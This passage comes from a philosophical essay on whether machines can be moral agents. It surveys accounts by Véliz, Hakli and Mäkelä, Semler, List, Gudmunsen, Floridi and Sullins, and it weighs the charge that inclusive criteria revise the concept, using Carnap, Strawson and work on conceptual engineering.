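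Stahl connected this to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. An interrogator talks about morality with a human and a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the interrogator cannot tell which is which more often than chance. Stahl expected computers to fail for a long time. Following Wittgenstein, he held that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and computers took no part in using language. Another obstacle is that one has to understand moral conversations to take part in them, but also has to take part in them to understand them. Children overcome this through upbringing. Stahl thought a machine might need a body, emotions and the ability to learn before it could do the same.

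The prediction now looks wrong, because language models, which learn from an enormous record of how people use words, can ask about the skater and the lorry without any programmer having listed these possibilities. This affects Stahl's argument, since he accepts the test for the sake of argument and says that nothing rules out a machine's passing it. But he adds that the moral status of a machine that passed would need further debate, and that moral reasoning may require emotions and equality with human beings. A critic who relies on these requirements is no longer objecting that the machine misses the relevant facts.

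### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral Zombies*, denies that we can coherently imagine such a being as a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak, insult people and betray them, but it would feel no guilt about a betrayal and no joy at saving a life. Véliz grants that we can imagine a zombie doing good and harm, since hurricanes do harm without being agents.

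Véliz argues that algorithms are like moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, such as choosing whom to hire. She holds that moral agency requires sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, because a being could conceivably experience colours, for example, without any of its experiences feeling good or bad.

Véliz argues that an agent acts for a moral reason only if something matters to it, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it does not know what aching arms feel like and does not want to relieve them. It is following an instruction, and its so-called values are "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each. Véliz traces this view to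 Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act without feeling.

Many of Véliz's examples, however, have nothing to do with feeling. She points out that algorithms that find poor people who might sign up for expensive, nearly worthless degrees cannot decide to leave for more ethical work, and that a killer robot cannot reflect on the war and become a pacifist. These are good reasons to deny that such machines are moral agents, but some moral zombies would do these things, because a moral zombie behaves exactly as a human would. The examples show that moral agents must be able to question their goals, which most of the strict accounts would accept.

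Only the argument about feeling applies to the zombie, and Véliz puts it more cautiously. If a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back, Véliz finds it "unclear" whether it is responding to the woman's reason. Véliz also cites psychopaths, who often have normal intelligence and can repeat moral arguments but do not seem to feel their force. This shows that intelligence is not enough. But Véliz acknowledges that psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so they are not evidence about what happens without any sentience.

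Véliz also has a practical worry that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and owners who are really to blame may escape notice. That danger is real, but it is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, and it would exist even if some algorithms were moral agents.

### An engineered past

In most of these arguments, a philosopher names a capacity, says that moral agents must have it and points out that robots do not. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), observe that roboticists can always reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant the robot every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions, awareness of its responsibility and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that it still might not be a moral agent, because of how it acquired these capacities.

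They borrow a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

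Mele also says that Beth's history is a problem because it gave her *compelled* values. A value is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. The agent need not have had other values first. Mele imagines a devil that creates someone with certain values already fixed, and he counts those values as compelled too.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position as the devil's creature. A robot that learns still needs an initial goal, such as a reward function (a rule that scores its results), because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Its engineers choose that goal, and the robot cannot discard it. The goal steers everything the robot learns, so the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in that goal. This would rule out Sullins's caregiver even if it loved Ruth.

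One reply is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this and say that the kind of shaping matters, since ordinary upbringing does not bypass a person's control as brainwashing does. But they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so evolution could be a source. Nobody chooses to dislike pain or want company, and few people could stop. If starting out with such values undermines autonomy, human beings are not autonomous either.

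Hakli and Mäkelä might answer that people can change. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing and ends up a peace activist. But he presumably changes because he already cares about something else, such as other people's suffering. A robot with several goals and the ability to reflect on them might change in the same way.

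If the robot can give up values that its engineers gave it, those values are not compelled. If it cannot, it lacks a capacity that the soldier's son has, and Hakli and Mäkelä have not granted it every capacity after all. Their argument is strongest if limited to a robot with one fixed goal that no amount of reflection could alter, and many actual designs do seem to be like that. Hakli and Mäkelä make only modest claims for the argument, presenting it as a way to explain the common intuition that robots are not moral agents.

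Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, apply the same reasoning to groups made up of people and machines. Some philosophers have suggested that a robot could be partly responsible for what such a group does. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be even partly responsible.

### Four demanding conditions

Semler sets a high standard for moral agency but does not require consciousness. People often assume that a high standard must include consciousness, and Semler counts Johnson and Stahl among those who seem to presuppose this requirement without saying so. Semler argues that philosophers and engineers could build a robot that is a moral agent if they could give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The argument goes through four capacities that moral agency requires.

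A moral agent must act intentionally, so its beliefs, desires and intentions must cause its behaviour in the right way. Someone can hold a belief for years without feeling anything. Desires seem to offer better support for the view that moral agency requires consciousness, since wanting something often has a feel to it. But a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard and feel nothing. She may feel pleasure when she gets it, but that pleasure is an effect of satisfying the desire, not the desire itself. Intentions mostly consist in having a plan.

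The agent must be able to use moral concepts such as wrongness flexibly. For example, an agent that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The agent should also be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Pain is the hardest concept for Semler's robot, which has never felt any. Semler replies that we use a third-person concept of pain whenever we think about somebody else's. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.

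Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Semler illustrates the first two with a man called Aleks, who can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant and treat it as a reason against the quick route. The third part is control over one's decisions, so that different reasons would lead to a different choice. Semler's example is an agent who has to divide money between two people and would divide it differently if one had stolen from the other. A critic could test Floridi's H and W for this capacity with varied hospital cases, in which some patients refuse treatment and others consent.

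**Moral understanding.** Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a good rulebook without understanding why its rules are right. For understanding, Semler adopts a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose a nurse read Ruth's diary, which was wrong because the diary was private. Someone who understands why it was wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer from the diary's privacy that reading it was wrong, and work out that reading Ruth's letters would be wrong for a similar reason. If told only that one of these acts was wrong, they can supply the reason. These are all abilities to reason, and none seems to require feeling anything.

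These conditions exclude nearly everything that the inclusive criteria admit. MENACE, the matchbox machine, has no beliefs, and neither does an email filter on most theories of belief. Sullins's robot caregiver would qualify only if its sense of duty were more than a convenient description of its behavior. But if the engineers succeeded, their robot would be a moral agent that might have no welfare. If it were not conscious, and only conscious beings can be moral patients, nobody could wrong it. It would then be a moral agent but not a moral patient, like Aristotle's God in Floridi's example.

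### Does understanding need some experience?

Semler answers several objections, including Véliz's claim that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason to respond to it. Semler replies that people sometimes decide by reasoning alone, even when their feelings pull the other way. Semler adds that if we learned that no feelings had influenced someone's series of sensible moral decisions, we would not call that person unresponsive to reasons.

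Another objection is that an agent without feelings would have no motivation to do right. Semler answers that few philosophers believe people act only to get pleasant feelings. If someone can help a stranger just because it is right, motivation does not require anticipating a feeling. An agent without consciousness could want others to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do.

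A further objection is that moral agents need empathy. Psychopaths can tell what others feel but do not share the feeling, and some philosophers conclude that sharing it is necessary for moral agency. Semler points out that psychopaths might be bad moral agents. Alternatively, they might not be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves, another of their known difficulties.

The most serious objection is that moral understanding requires at least some experience, even if no particular one. Véliz, for example, says that a woman who has never given birth can sympathize with another in labour because she knows what pain is. Semler responds with cases in which understanding goes beyond experience. Ordinary sadness does not enable Mel to understand what a depressed person is going through, but people who have never been refugees can see why being one matters morally. We know that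 it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

These cases do not answer the objection, because everybody in them has felt something bad. A person who has never eaten a mango can understand that it is sweet, but that is because they have tasted sugar. The octopus example might even help Véliz, since our concern for an octopus's pain may come from assuming that it is bad in roughly the way ours is. Semler acknowledges that the argument is speculative, because there are no beings that have moral understanding but no experiences.

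Semler's other reply is that defenders of the requirement must explain what experience adds to knowing that pain is bad. One answer is that explanations have to end somewhere, and the explanation of why pain is bad ends with the experience of it. If a child asks why it is wrong to kick the dog, we say that it hurts the dog. If the child asks what is so bad about that, we can say little except that the child knows what being hurt is like. Semler's robot doesn't know what being hurt is like, so it has to rely on what people have told it or on the observation that animals avoid pain, and neither explains why pain is worth avoiding.

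That gap seems real, but it covers only part of morality. Cheating in an exam, breaking a promise to a dead friend and reading Ruth's diary without her ever finding out are all wrong, though possibly nobody suffers from them. The robot could understand these wrongs as well as we do. People can also have gaps in their understanding, even large ones, and still be moral agents. The objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that an unconscious robot could fully understand cruelty, and a weaker reason to deny that it could be a moral agent at all.

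Semler intends the argument to shift the burden of proof to those who require consciousness for moral agency, and it does. It is less likely to persuade those who think that responsibility consists largely in being open to emotions such as resentment and guilt. Semler concedes that they may treat the argument as a reason to keep their theory.

### Companies and evolved machines

Some philosophers point to companies, universities and states as more familiar examples of moral agents without consciousness. People say that an oil company polluted a river and should have known better, though few think the company has experiences beyond those of its staff. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has beliefs and goals that are not simply those of its members. On their account, a group can be responsible if it faces morally significant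 choices, can make moral judgements about them and controls what it does.

In 2021 List applied the comparison to AI, arguing that an artificial system that met the same conditions could, like a company, be a responsible moral agent without being conscious. List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or if somebody has agreed to accept liability for them. Consciousness would instead matter to whether such systems deserve a stronger moral status of their own. Migle Laukyte had similarly argued in 2017 that artificial agents should have rights like those of group agents, provided they meet the conditions on which groups receive them.

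The comparison is useful but limited. As Semler points out, a company is not conscious but its members are, and a defender of the consciousness requirement can say that this is why companies can be moral agents. The oil company's board members can feel ashamed when they consider the river, whereas a program has no members to feel ashamed on its behalf. Semler's argument therefore does not rely on groups.

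Hakli and Mäkelä use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The members of a group give it its purpose, design its decision procedure, and carry out everything it does. Hakli and Mäkelä infer that the members bear the responsibility and that it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right. They admit that this reasoning does not transfer neatly to robots, which at some point start to operate without continuous human control, so they need the argument from history for robots.

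Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. One of Gudmunsen's reasons for not requiring consciousness is that people are good at telling which non-human beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people could identify gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, even though its atomic number is what makes it gold.

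Like List and Pettit in their account of groups, Gudmunsen holds that intentional states are functional states that others can suitably interpret as beliefs and goals. Many artificial systems already have such states, but they are not normally autonomous and responsive to moral reasons at the same time.

Engineers could build a robot that sends each difficult case to a panel of wise people and does whatever the panel recommends. The robot would respond well to moral reasons, changing its conduct whenever the relevant facts changed, but the judgement would be the panel's. Gudmunsen calls this moral deference, and thinks that many systems that respond to moral reasons depend on it. If engineers instead build the right responses into the machine, its values are theirs, and Gudmunsen agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä that this usually prevents it from being autonomous. If the machine is made more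 independent of both the panel and the engineers, it is no longer guaranteed to respond to moral reasons.

Gudmunsen suggests that artificial organisms might evolve to respond to moral reasons in a simulated environment that rewards cooperation. Humans, after all, came to respond to moral reasons without anyone designing them to. Researchers in "artificial life" already evolve simple programs in this way. The proposal works only if design and natural selection differ in a way that matters for autonomy. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that a value can be compelled without an agent imposing it, evolved machines would have compelled values too. Gudmunsen can reply that human values would then also be compelled, which is a better reason to reject that part of their argument than to deny that people are autonomous.

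### The accounts compared

The table lists what each account requires of a moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that the robot meets the conditions marked "Left open", without deciding whether those conditions are necessary. Johnson names no condition about origin, but argues that human design and use prevent a computer system from acting on its own.

| | Consciousness | Intentional states | Moral understanding | Capacity for responsibility | Origin |
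|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sullins | no | apparent ones | apparent sense of duty | a role with duties | no |
| Himma | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Johnson | not stated | yes, with a free intending to act | not listed | yes | human design counts against it |
| Stahl | emotions, perhaps | not discussed | yes | a separate question | must learn through social life |
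| Véliz | yes, as sentience | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | left open | left open | left open | yes | values must not be compelled |
| Semler | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| List | no | yes | ability to make moral judgements | yes | no |
| Gudmunsen | no | yes | responsiveness to moral reasons | yes | designed machines usually fail |

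## The charge that inclusive criteria change the concept

Johnson, Véliz, and Hakli and Mäkelä each name something that an email filter or a robot caregiver lacks. Floridi and Sanders can reply to each that moral agency never required it. Semler objects to this kind of reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calling accounts like those of Floridi and Sanders and of Sullins "highly revisionary" because they replace the usual criteria with new, more inclusive ones. If Semler is right, Floridi, Sanders and Sullins have shown that some machines fit a new concept with an old name, and whether machines are moral agents in the usual sense is still an open question.

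### How Semler sorts the accounts

Semler's Oxford thesis sorts writers on artificial moral agency by what they do with the concept that philosophers already had.

*Separatist* accounts use "artificial moral agent" as a technical term with its own meaning. It may mean a machine that operates where its behaviour has moral consequences, or an ideal for engineers to aim at. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, for example, want to develop systems that behave as if they were moral agents, and care less about whether the systems really are. Semler worries that the name could mislead people. A hospital manager who reads that a new dosing system is an "artificial moral agent" may well conclude that the system can tell right from wrong.

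*Revisionist* accounts change the definition of moral agency so that AI systems can meet it. Semler classes Floridi and Sanders as revisionists, along with Sullins and several others who took up the idea of mindless morality. Mark Coeckelbergh is also a revisionist, since he proposes asking whether an entity appears to us as a morally responsible agent instead of asking what capacities it has. Some revisionists place people and artefacts on a single scale. In 2005, Miller and Larson put human moral agents at one end and things like speed bumps at the other. They think people have built a moral intention into a speed bump, not that it is a moral agent. The sorting is rough in places, since Semler lists Grodzinsky and colleagues among the writers who draw on mindless morality, although they argue that a program that cannot modify its own table is not a moral agent.

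*Accommodating* accounts keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it. Most writers take this approach, but Johnson and Véliz say no, while List and Laukyte think that suitably organized systems could qualify. So someone can be optimistic about machines without being a revisionist. List and Floridi both allow for artificial moral agents, but List's claim is mainly about how a machine could work, while Floridi's is mainly about what we should mean by "moral agent".

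Semler allows revision in principle but holds that revisionists must explain why the concept needs revising and what grounds their proposal, and finds that they often fall short. Semler argues that better technology is not reason enough, borrowing a comparison from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, who pointed out that learning to climb higher trees does not help anyone reach the moon.

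Someone who explains why a concept needs revising still has to defend the particular revision. Floridi worries that nobody can look into another mind. Even if that is a good reason to revise a concept that requires intentions, it doesn't favour interactivity, autonomy and adaptability over other observable conditions, such as treating a patient's refusal as a reason to stop.

### The steps of the charge

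Semler states the demand in a few sentences and does not set out a full argument. Spelled out, it would go roughly like this:

1. The established concept of a moral agent applies only to things that can act for reasons and can, at least in normal cases, answer for what they do.
2. A thing can meet the criteria of Floridi and Sanders, or of Sullins, without being able to do either.
3. Anyone who drops conditions that belong to a concept, and so admits things that the concept excluded, has replaced the concept.
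4. So Floridi and Sanders and Sullins have replaced the concept of a moral agent, and their arguments do not show that any machine falls under the established one.
5. Replacing a concept needs a justification, and nobody has given a good one for this replacement.
6. So their arguments give us no reason to regard any machine as a moral agent.

Himma's claim that moral agency is "conceptually associated" with being accountable, in the ordinary sense of having to answer for one's acts, supports the first step. The third step depends on the words "belong to". People sometimes drop a condition without changing the subject. Before Humphry Davy isolated potassium in 1807, people had thought of metals as heavy. Potassium was light enough to float on water, but Davy classed it as a metal because it was shiny and malleable, conducted heat and electricity, and combined with other substances as metals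 do. Heaviness turned out to be only a usual feature of metals.

Floridi could say that having a mind is to moral agency what weight was to metals. Semler leaves room for this, warning that features that accompany moral agency in people may not be part of it. But Davy could drop the weight requirement because his new metals shared so many other properties with familiar ones. If we drop intentions, understanding and responsiveness to reasons from moral agency, all that remains is the ability to learn from interactions and to do good or harm. A puppy that chews up a violin has both abilities, so this change leaves much less of the original concept than Davy's did.

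Critics who call an account revisionary may be making any of three complaints, and each needs its own answer. One is that the author has changed the subject. Suppose two people disagree about whether a dosing system did wrong when it killed a patient. Learning that the system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable will not settle their disagreement if neither of them was asking about those properties.

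Equivocation is more serious, because it makes an unsupported conclusion look proved. Suppose a shop announces that it will call any brown material "leather". The announcement is odd but honest. If the shop then promises that its plastic shoes will wear like leather, it is using the new meaning to call the shoes leather and the old meaning to suggest that they are durable. A philosopher makes the same mistake by counting a machine as a moral agent under inclusive criteria and then inferring something that follows only under stricter ones.

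An author can avoid both faults and still revise the concept without a reason. Even if the new usage misleads nobody, readers may wonder why the author didn't use an existing word for what the criteria describe.

### What Floridi says about revising

Floridi would hardly deny that the concept has changed. *The Ethics of Information* proposes "fully revising the concept of 'moral agent'" to free moral agency from the human basis that business ethicists still required. Twice in the same chapter, he calls widening the class of agents the "cost" of his approach, in inverted commas, and he thinks it is increasingly worth accepting. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of changing the subject covertly.

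In other passages, however, he writes as if he were reporting a discovery. He promises "clear and uncontroversial cases" in which a machine may qualify as a moral agent. He says that readers who cannot distinguish the human from the program in the hospital video will agree that the class of moral agents must include programs. He also says that opponents who tie moral agency to responsibility commit a fallacy. These claims do not fit a proposal to revise the concept. If Floridi is recommending a new concept, Johnson made no mistake by requiring an "intending to act", because she was using the old one.

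Floridi is milder in the chapter's conclusion, where he writes that the approach "complements the more traditional approach", which he traces from the Stoics through Montaigne and Descartes and which asks whether animals or machines have mental states and feelings. On that reading there are two concepts, one for each kind of inquiry, and Floridi is much closer to Semler's separatists than to the revisionists. This version of the account is the easiest to defend, but it gives up the claim that makes the account interesting. If the two concepts complement each other, the fact that a program is a moral agent in Floridi's sense does not count against anything Johnson or Himma says.

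We can check for equivocation by replacing the disputed term with its defining conditions and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Floridi's argument mostly passes. His claim becomes "A learning system that can cause good or evil is the source of the good or evil it causes," which is true but unsurprising, and he explicitly refuses to infer that the system deserves blame. His scheme of censure is an exception, because deletion looks like a penalty only under the old concept.

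### Whether Sullins gets rights too cheaply

Sullins draws stronger conclusions. In the abstract of *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, he claims that robots can be "real moral agents" in certain circumstances, and that any robot meeting all three criteria has rights as well as responsibilities.

If we replace the term "moral agent" with the criteria, responsibilities still follow, in the sense of duties, but rights do not. We may have to describe a robot as trying to help Ruth, the patient who refused her pill, but we can't infer from this what anyone owes the robot, so the rights appear to come from the term rather than the criteria.

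Sullins has a partial defence. Some rights go with a role and do not depend on the welfare of whoever fills it. An ambulance has right of way, but not for its own sake. If a robot has a duty to reach Ruth when she falls, other people should not block the corridor, and we might call this the robot's right to pass. Sullins's remark that people would need a good reason to get in a robot's way makes sense if read this way. But such a right is really Ruth's, and it would lapse if she went home. It doesn't amount to the moral status Sullins has in mind when he suggests that a very conscientious robot might rank above us. The complaint of equivocation is therefore fair when it comes to rights, and answering it would require an argument about the robot's own interests.

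### Carnap's standards

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap explained when it is legitimate to replace one concept with another, a procedure he called *explication*. One of his examples is "fish". People once used the word for more or less any animal that lived in water. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the narrower one supports far more generalizations. Carnap held that a good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. The similarity need not be close, and simplicity matters least, mainly helping to choose between candidates that are otherwise equally good.

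Floridi ought to welcome this standard. In the preface to *The Ethics of Information*, he complains that people accept that whales are not fish and that the earth moves round the sun, yet treat a counterintuitive claim in ethics as silly. If zoologists could overrule ordinary speakers about whales, perhaps philosophers can overrule them about moral agents, provided the new concept does as well as the zoologists' did.

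The new concept is similar to the old one in that both count ordinary adults as moral agents. But the new one also includes infants, because they interact, act without prompting, learn and can hurt people, and it excludes a nurse who can no longer learn. It also loses most of the inferences that made the old concept worth having. If someone is a moral agent in the old sense, we can usually infer that it makes sense to ask for their reasons, expect an apology or resent what they did. We can't infer any of this about a filter that is a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Sullins's criteria do better here, because we could at least ask a robot for its reasons if it behaves as though it had duties.

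Floridi and Sanders ought to do best on exactness, since they define agency in terms of states and transition rules, which are much clearer than "knowing right from wrong". But this precision doesn't extend to what makes an agent moral. That depends on whether the system can cause good or evil, and "good" and "evil" are no more exact than the notions they replace. Sullins makes little attempt at exactness, as words like "significantly" and "forced" suggest.

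Carnap cared most about fruitfulness, which for a scientific concept means appearing in many general laws. In ethics, we can ask whether there are useful general truths about all and only the things the new concept covers. The claim that we should stop them if they do harm is too broad, because it also applies to rivers. A better candidate is that testing a system before release is not enough, because the system will change afterward. This is true of a filter or dosing system that keeps learning, but not of one whose program never changes. But it is a useful truth about adaptable systems, and engineers can state it and act on it without deciding whether anything is a moral agent.

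The criteria are simple, but this does not help much, because Carnap used simplicity only to choose between concepts that meet his other requirements equally well. By his standards, Floridi and Sanders offer a decent replacement for "agent" as engineers use the word, but a poor one for "moral agent".

### Strawson's objection and a reply

In a 1963 essay on Carnap, P. F. Strawson thought that Carnap's procedure was beside the point for some questions. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. The textbook may be excellent, but it does not address what is troubling the person. The family of a patient killed by a dosing system may want to know whether anyone wronged her. If a philosopher replies that the system is a moral agent because it changes its own rules and can do harm, the family have learned something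 about the system, but they still do not know whether anyone wronged her.

Carnap answered that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that particular purposes call for special tools. This is a good answer for anyone who can say what the special purpose is. If Floridi's new concept is a special tool for managing software that learns, nobody has grounds to object to it, but nobody should use it to answer the family either.

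Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, give revisionists more support. "Conceptual engineering" is a recent name for assessing and improving concepts instead of only analysing them. They argue that the dispute over who is responsible when an AI system does harm that nobody intended or foresaw is largely about what "responsible" should mean. In their view, finding out what people already mean by the word would not settle it, because the existing concept may not be the best one. For example, even if most people applied the word "democracy" to any decision by majority vote, we could still ask whether that is the best concept to have, given how much respect we think democratic decisions deserve.

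This is a direct reply to Strawson. He assumes that the family's question is fine as it stands, whereas a conceptual engineer may say that the family are asking it with a faulty concept. To judge whether a concept is faulty, Himmelreich and Köhler look at the jobs it does. They list six for responsibility:

- keeping a record of what can go down to whose credit or discredit;
- settling who has to explain what happened;
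- teaching and communicating moral norms;
- determining what people deserve;
- giving people an incentive to behave well;
- deciding who has to compensate the victim.

Their test case concerns the people who operate AI systems, and they don't examine Floridi's criteria in this way. But "moral agent" picks out the beings to whom responsibility can apply, so the list is a fair place to start. Floridi's concept helps with the record, since it lets the hospital write down that the dosing system was the source of the death. It does not help with explaining, teaching or desert, because the criteria don't require the system to be able to give reasons or understand a norm, and Floridi rules out blame. Compensation requires somebody with money. Incentives are less clear. MENACE, the matchbox machine, loses a bead whenever it loses a game, and this improves its play. But the lost bead changes the odds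 of a move directly, without MENACE considering anything, whereas blame works as an incentive by giving people something to consider when they decide what to do.

One job out of six is a poor result, but Floridi has a fair response. He deliberately separates moral agency from responsibility, so he need not accept responsibility's jobs as tests for his concept. He can say that the new concept has other uses, such as stopping the search for a guilty human when there isn't one. The justification then depends entirely on whether those uses are valuable and whether they require this concept.

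Other writers on conceptual change question how far such a redesign can go. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, van de Poel argues that designers can shape specific concepts, which have a well-defined function, but run into practical and normative problems with generic ones, which lack one. Generic concepts can still change when the larger set of concepts around them changes. This distinction is hard to apply to "moral agent". Semler calls it a philosophical term of art, and few people outside philosophy would notice if it changed. But philosophers define it using "wrong", "blame" and "duty", which are everyday words that no philosopher is in a position to redesign. A less ambitious revisionist could leave the term alone and design something specific, such as a legal category for systems that keep learning after they are sold.

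Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguish conceptual gaps, overlaps and misalignments as ways in which new technology can upset our concepts. Floridi's reason for revising the concept of a moral agent seems to be that there is a gap, because some harms are neither natural disasters nor the doing of any guilty person, and we have no good word for what causes them. But a gap calls for a new word, and Floridi and Sanders had already coined one when they wrote about "artificial evil" in 2001. Johnson proposed another, "moral entity". Extending "moral agent" to these cases as well has greater drawbacks and does not obviously capture anything that these words miss.

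### Keeping the concept and changing the evidence

Some defenders of inclusive criteria say that the old concept of moral agency is defective. *Moral encounters of the artificial kind*, a thesis from Stellenbosch University, argues that the standard account of agency makes unwarranted metaphysical assumptions even about human beings. Requiring moral agents to have internal states raises the problem of other minds, since nobody can directly observe anyone else's experiences. The thesis therefore offers a functionalist alternative, which judges agency by what a thing does and leaves room for artificial moral agents.

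If this argument worked, it would meet Semler's demand for a reason to revise. But there is a less drastic way to deal with the problem of other minds. Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020) describes a proposal by Linda Johansson, who grants, for the sake of argument, that moral agency may require desires, beliefs and perhaps even consciousness. She argues that since we recognize these in one another by observable signs, we should treat anything that shows the same signs *as if* it had them. People would still judge machines by their behaviour, as the functionalist wants, and the concept of a moral agent would stay the same.

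Behdadi and Munthe think this undercuts the case for reform. On their reading, Floridi and Sanders argue that we should drop the requirement of consciousness if we do not need it. If Johansson is right, we can keep both the requirement and our everyday practice, so that reason for dropping it disappears. We learn the temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but if we defined temperature as that height, we could not say that a broken thermometer gives the wrong temperature. Likewise, someone who defines moral agency by its outward signs cannot say that a machine built only to produce those signs lacks moral agency.

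Behdadi and Munthe allow that reformers could still succeed by showing that treating machines "as if" they were moral agents is not enough and that we need a real change in how we see them. Ryan Tonkens, for example, has argued that machines with the observable features we usually take to indicate consciousness are conscious, and don't merely deserve to be treated that way. But this is a claim about machines rather than about the concept of moral agency, so if it is true, the old concept may apply to them without revision.

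### Whether there is one concept to revise

The charge assumes an established concept of moral agency, which Behdadi and Munthe doubt exists. They find that writers on artificial moral agency disagree even on how agency is related to responsibility. Some hold that a machine could do wrong without being responsible, others that nothing can be a moral agent unless it is responsible, and others that something could be responsible without being a moral agent. New terms such as "quasi-responsibility", "surrogate agency" and "virtual" moral agency have added to the confusion. Outside this debate, they say, philosophers usually assume that one can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. If that is right, Himma's link between agency and accountability is too loose to support the charge, and Floridi's view is less unusual than it seems.

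The usual assumption fits Oedipus better than it fits programs, because Oedipus was not to blame for one particular act, whereas a program could never be to blame for anything. Behdadi and Munthe themselves write that moral agency makes someone *eligible* for praise and blame. On that view, a program that can never be eligible is still not a moral agent.

The variety of concepts of moral agency also gives inclusive criteria only limited support. A filter that learns to sort mail does not satisfy any of Semler's eight senses of "moral agent" merely by being interactive, autonomous and adaptable, unless its owner's expectation that it will not lose mail counts as a moral standard. So even if there is no single established concept, Floridi's concept departs from all the established ones. The variety does mean, however, that critics should say which concept they accuse him of abandoning.

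Behdadi and Munthe conclude, more boldly, that philosophers should stop asking what the conditions for moral agency are. They propose asking instead how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, which they think we can do without using the term. For a hospital, the questions might be whether a dosing system may overrule a nurse, and who must explain its decision to the family. They warn that any answer will run into a *demarcation problem*, because a rule that keeps all machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it, and a rule that admits all those people may also admit machines that don't belong.

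They add a precautionary argument, that it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it is not than to exclude a real one. This is not obvious, because wrongly excluding a moral agent would deny it a standing it deserves, but wrongly including a program may let its builders escape scrutiny, which is Véliz's worry about algorithms. Floridi makes a related argument about value, that we need good reasons to start hating things but not to start loving them. That may be true of respect. But calling something a moral agent is not a kindness, at least in Floridi's own scheme, where we can then judge it evil and delete it.

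Semler thinks we should not give up the search for conditions, because moral agents are a morally important class and disagreement about the conditions is a reason to work harder on them. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English, gets on with people and whose inner workings scientists do not yet understand. We have no history with TJ, so we cannot use existing relationships and practices to decide what part TJ should play. Relationships and practices can also mislead us. A caller may warm to a voice on the telephone and then learn that it is a recording, and communities have often denied moral standing to people merely because they were different.

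Semler is right that we would have to find out what TJ can do. But this is a weaker objection to Behdadi and Munthe than Semler supposes, because they say explicitly that we can still consider every feature from the old debate when we decide on practices. They too could ask whether TJ understands evidence and cares about fairness before letting TJ sit on a jury. They just wouldn't ask whether these features make TJ a moral agent. That question matters less for jury service than for what we should think of TJ after a wrongful conviction, where Semler's side seems stronger. If TJ took a bribe, the other jurors would want to know whether TJ had done something wrong, and they couldn't learn that from any decision about the rules for juries.

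### The example of companies

Defenders of revision can point out that business ethicists made a similar change when they extended moral agency to companies, and that these ethicists are not generally accused of destroying the concept.

The precedent of corporate agency supports some extensions of the concept better than others. List and Pettit kept the requirement that a moral agent make moral judgements, and argued that a well-organized group can meet it. In Semler's terms, their account is accommodating, and it is not a precedent for Floridi's. Floridi recognizes the difference, and finds the corporate approach "unduly constrained" because it still relies on human beings, whom he describes as "like ghosts in the legal machine".

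The law is more inclusive than the philosophers, since it treats a company as a legal person whether or not the company makes anything List would recognize as a judgement. But legislators did this for particular purposes, such as letting a company own property and pay damages. If a parliament made learning programs legal persons for similar reasons, that would be conceptual engineering with a clear purpose, but it would not settle whether a program can do wrong.

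### Revisionary compared with what?

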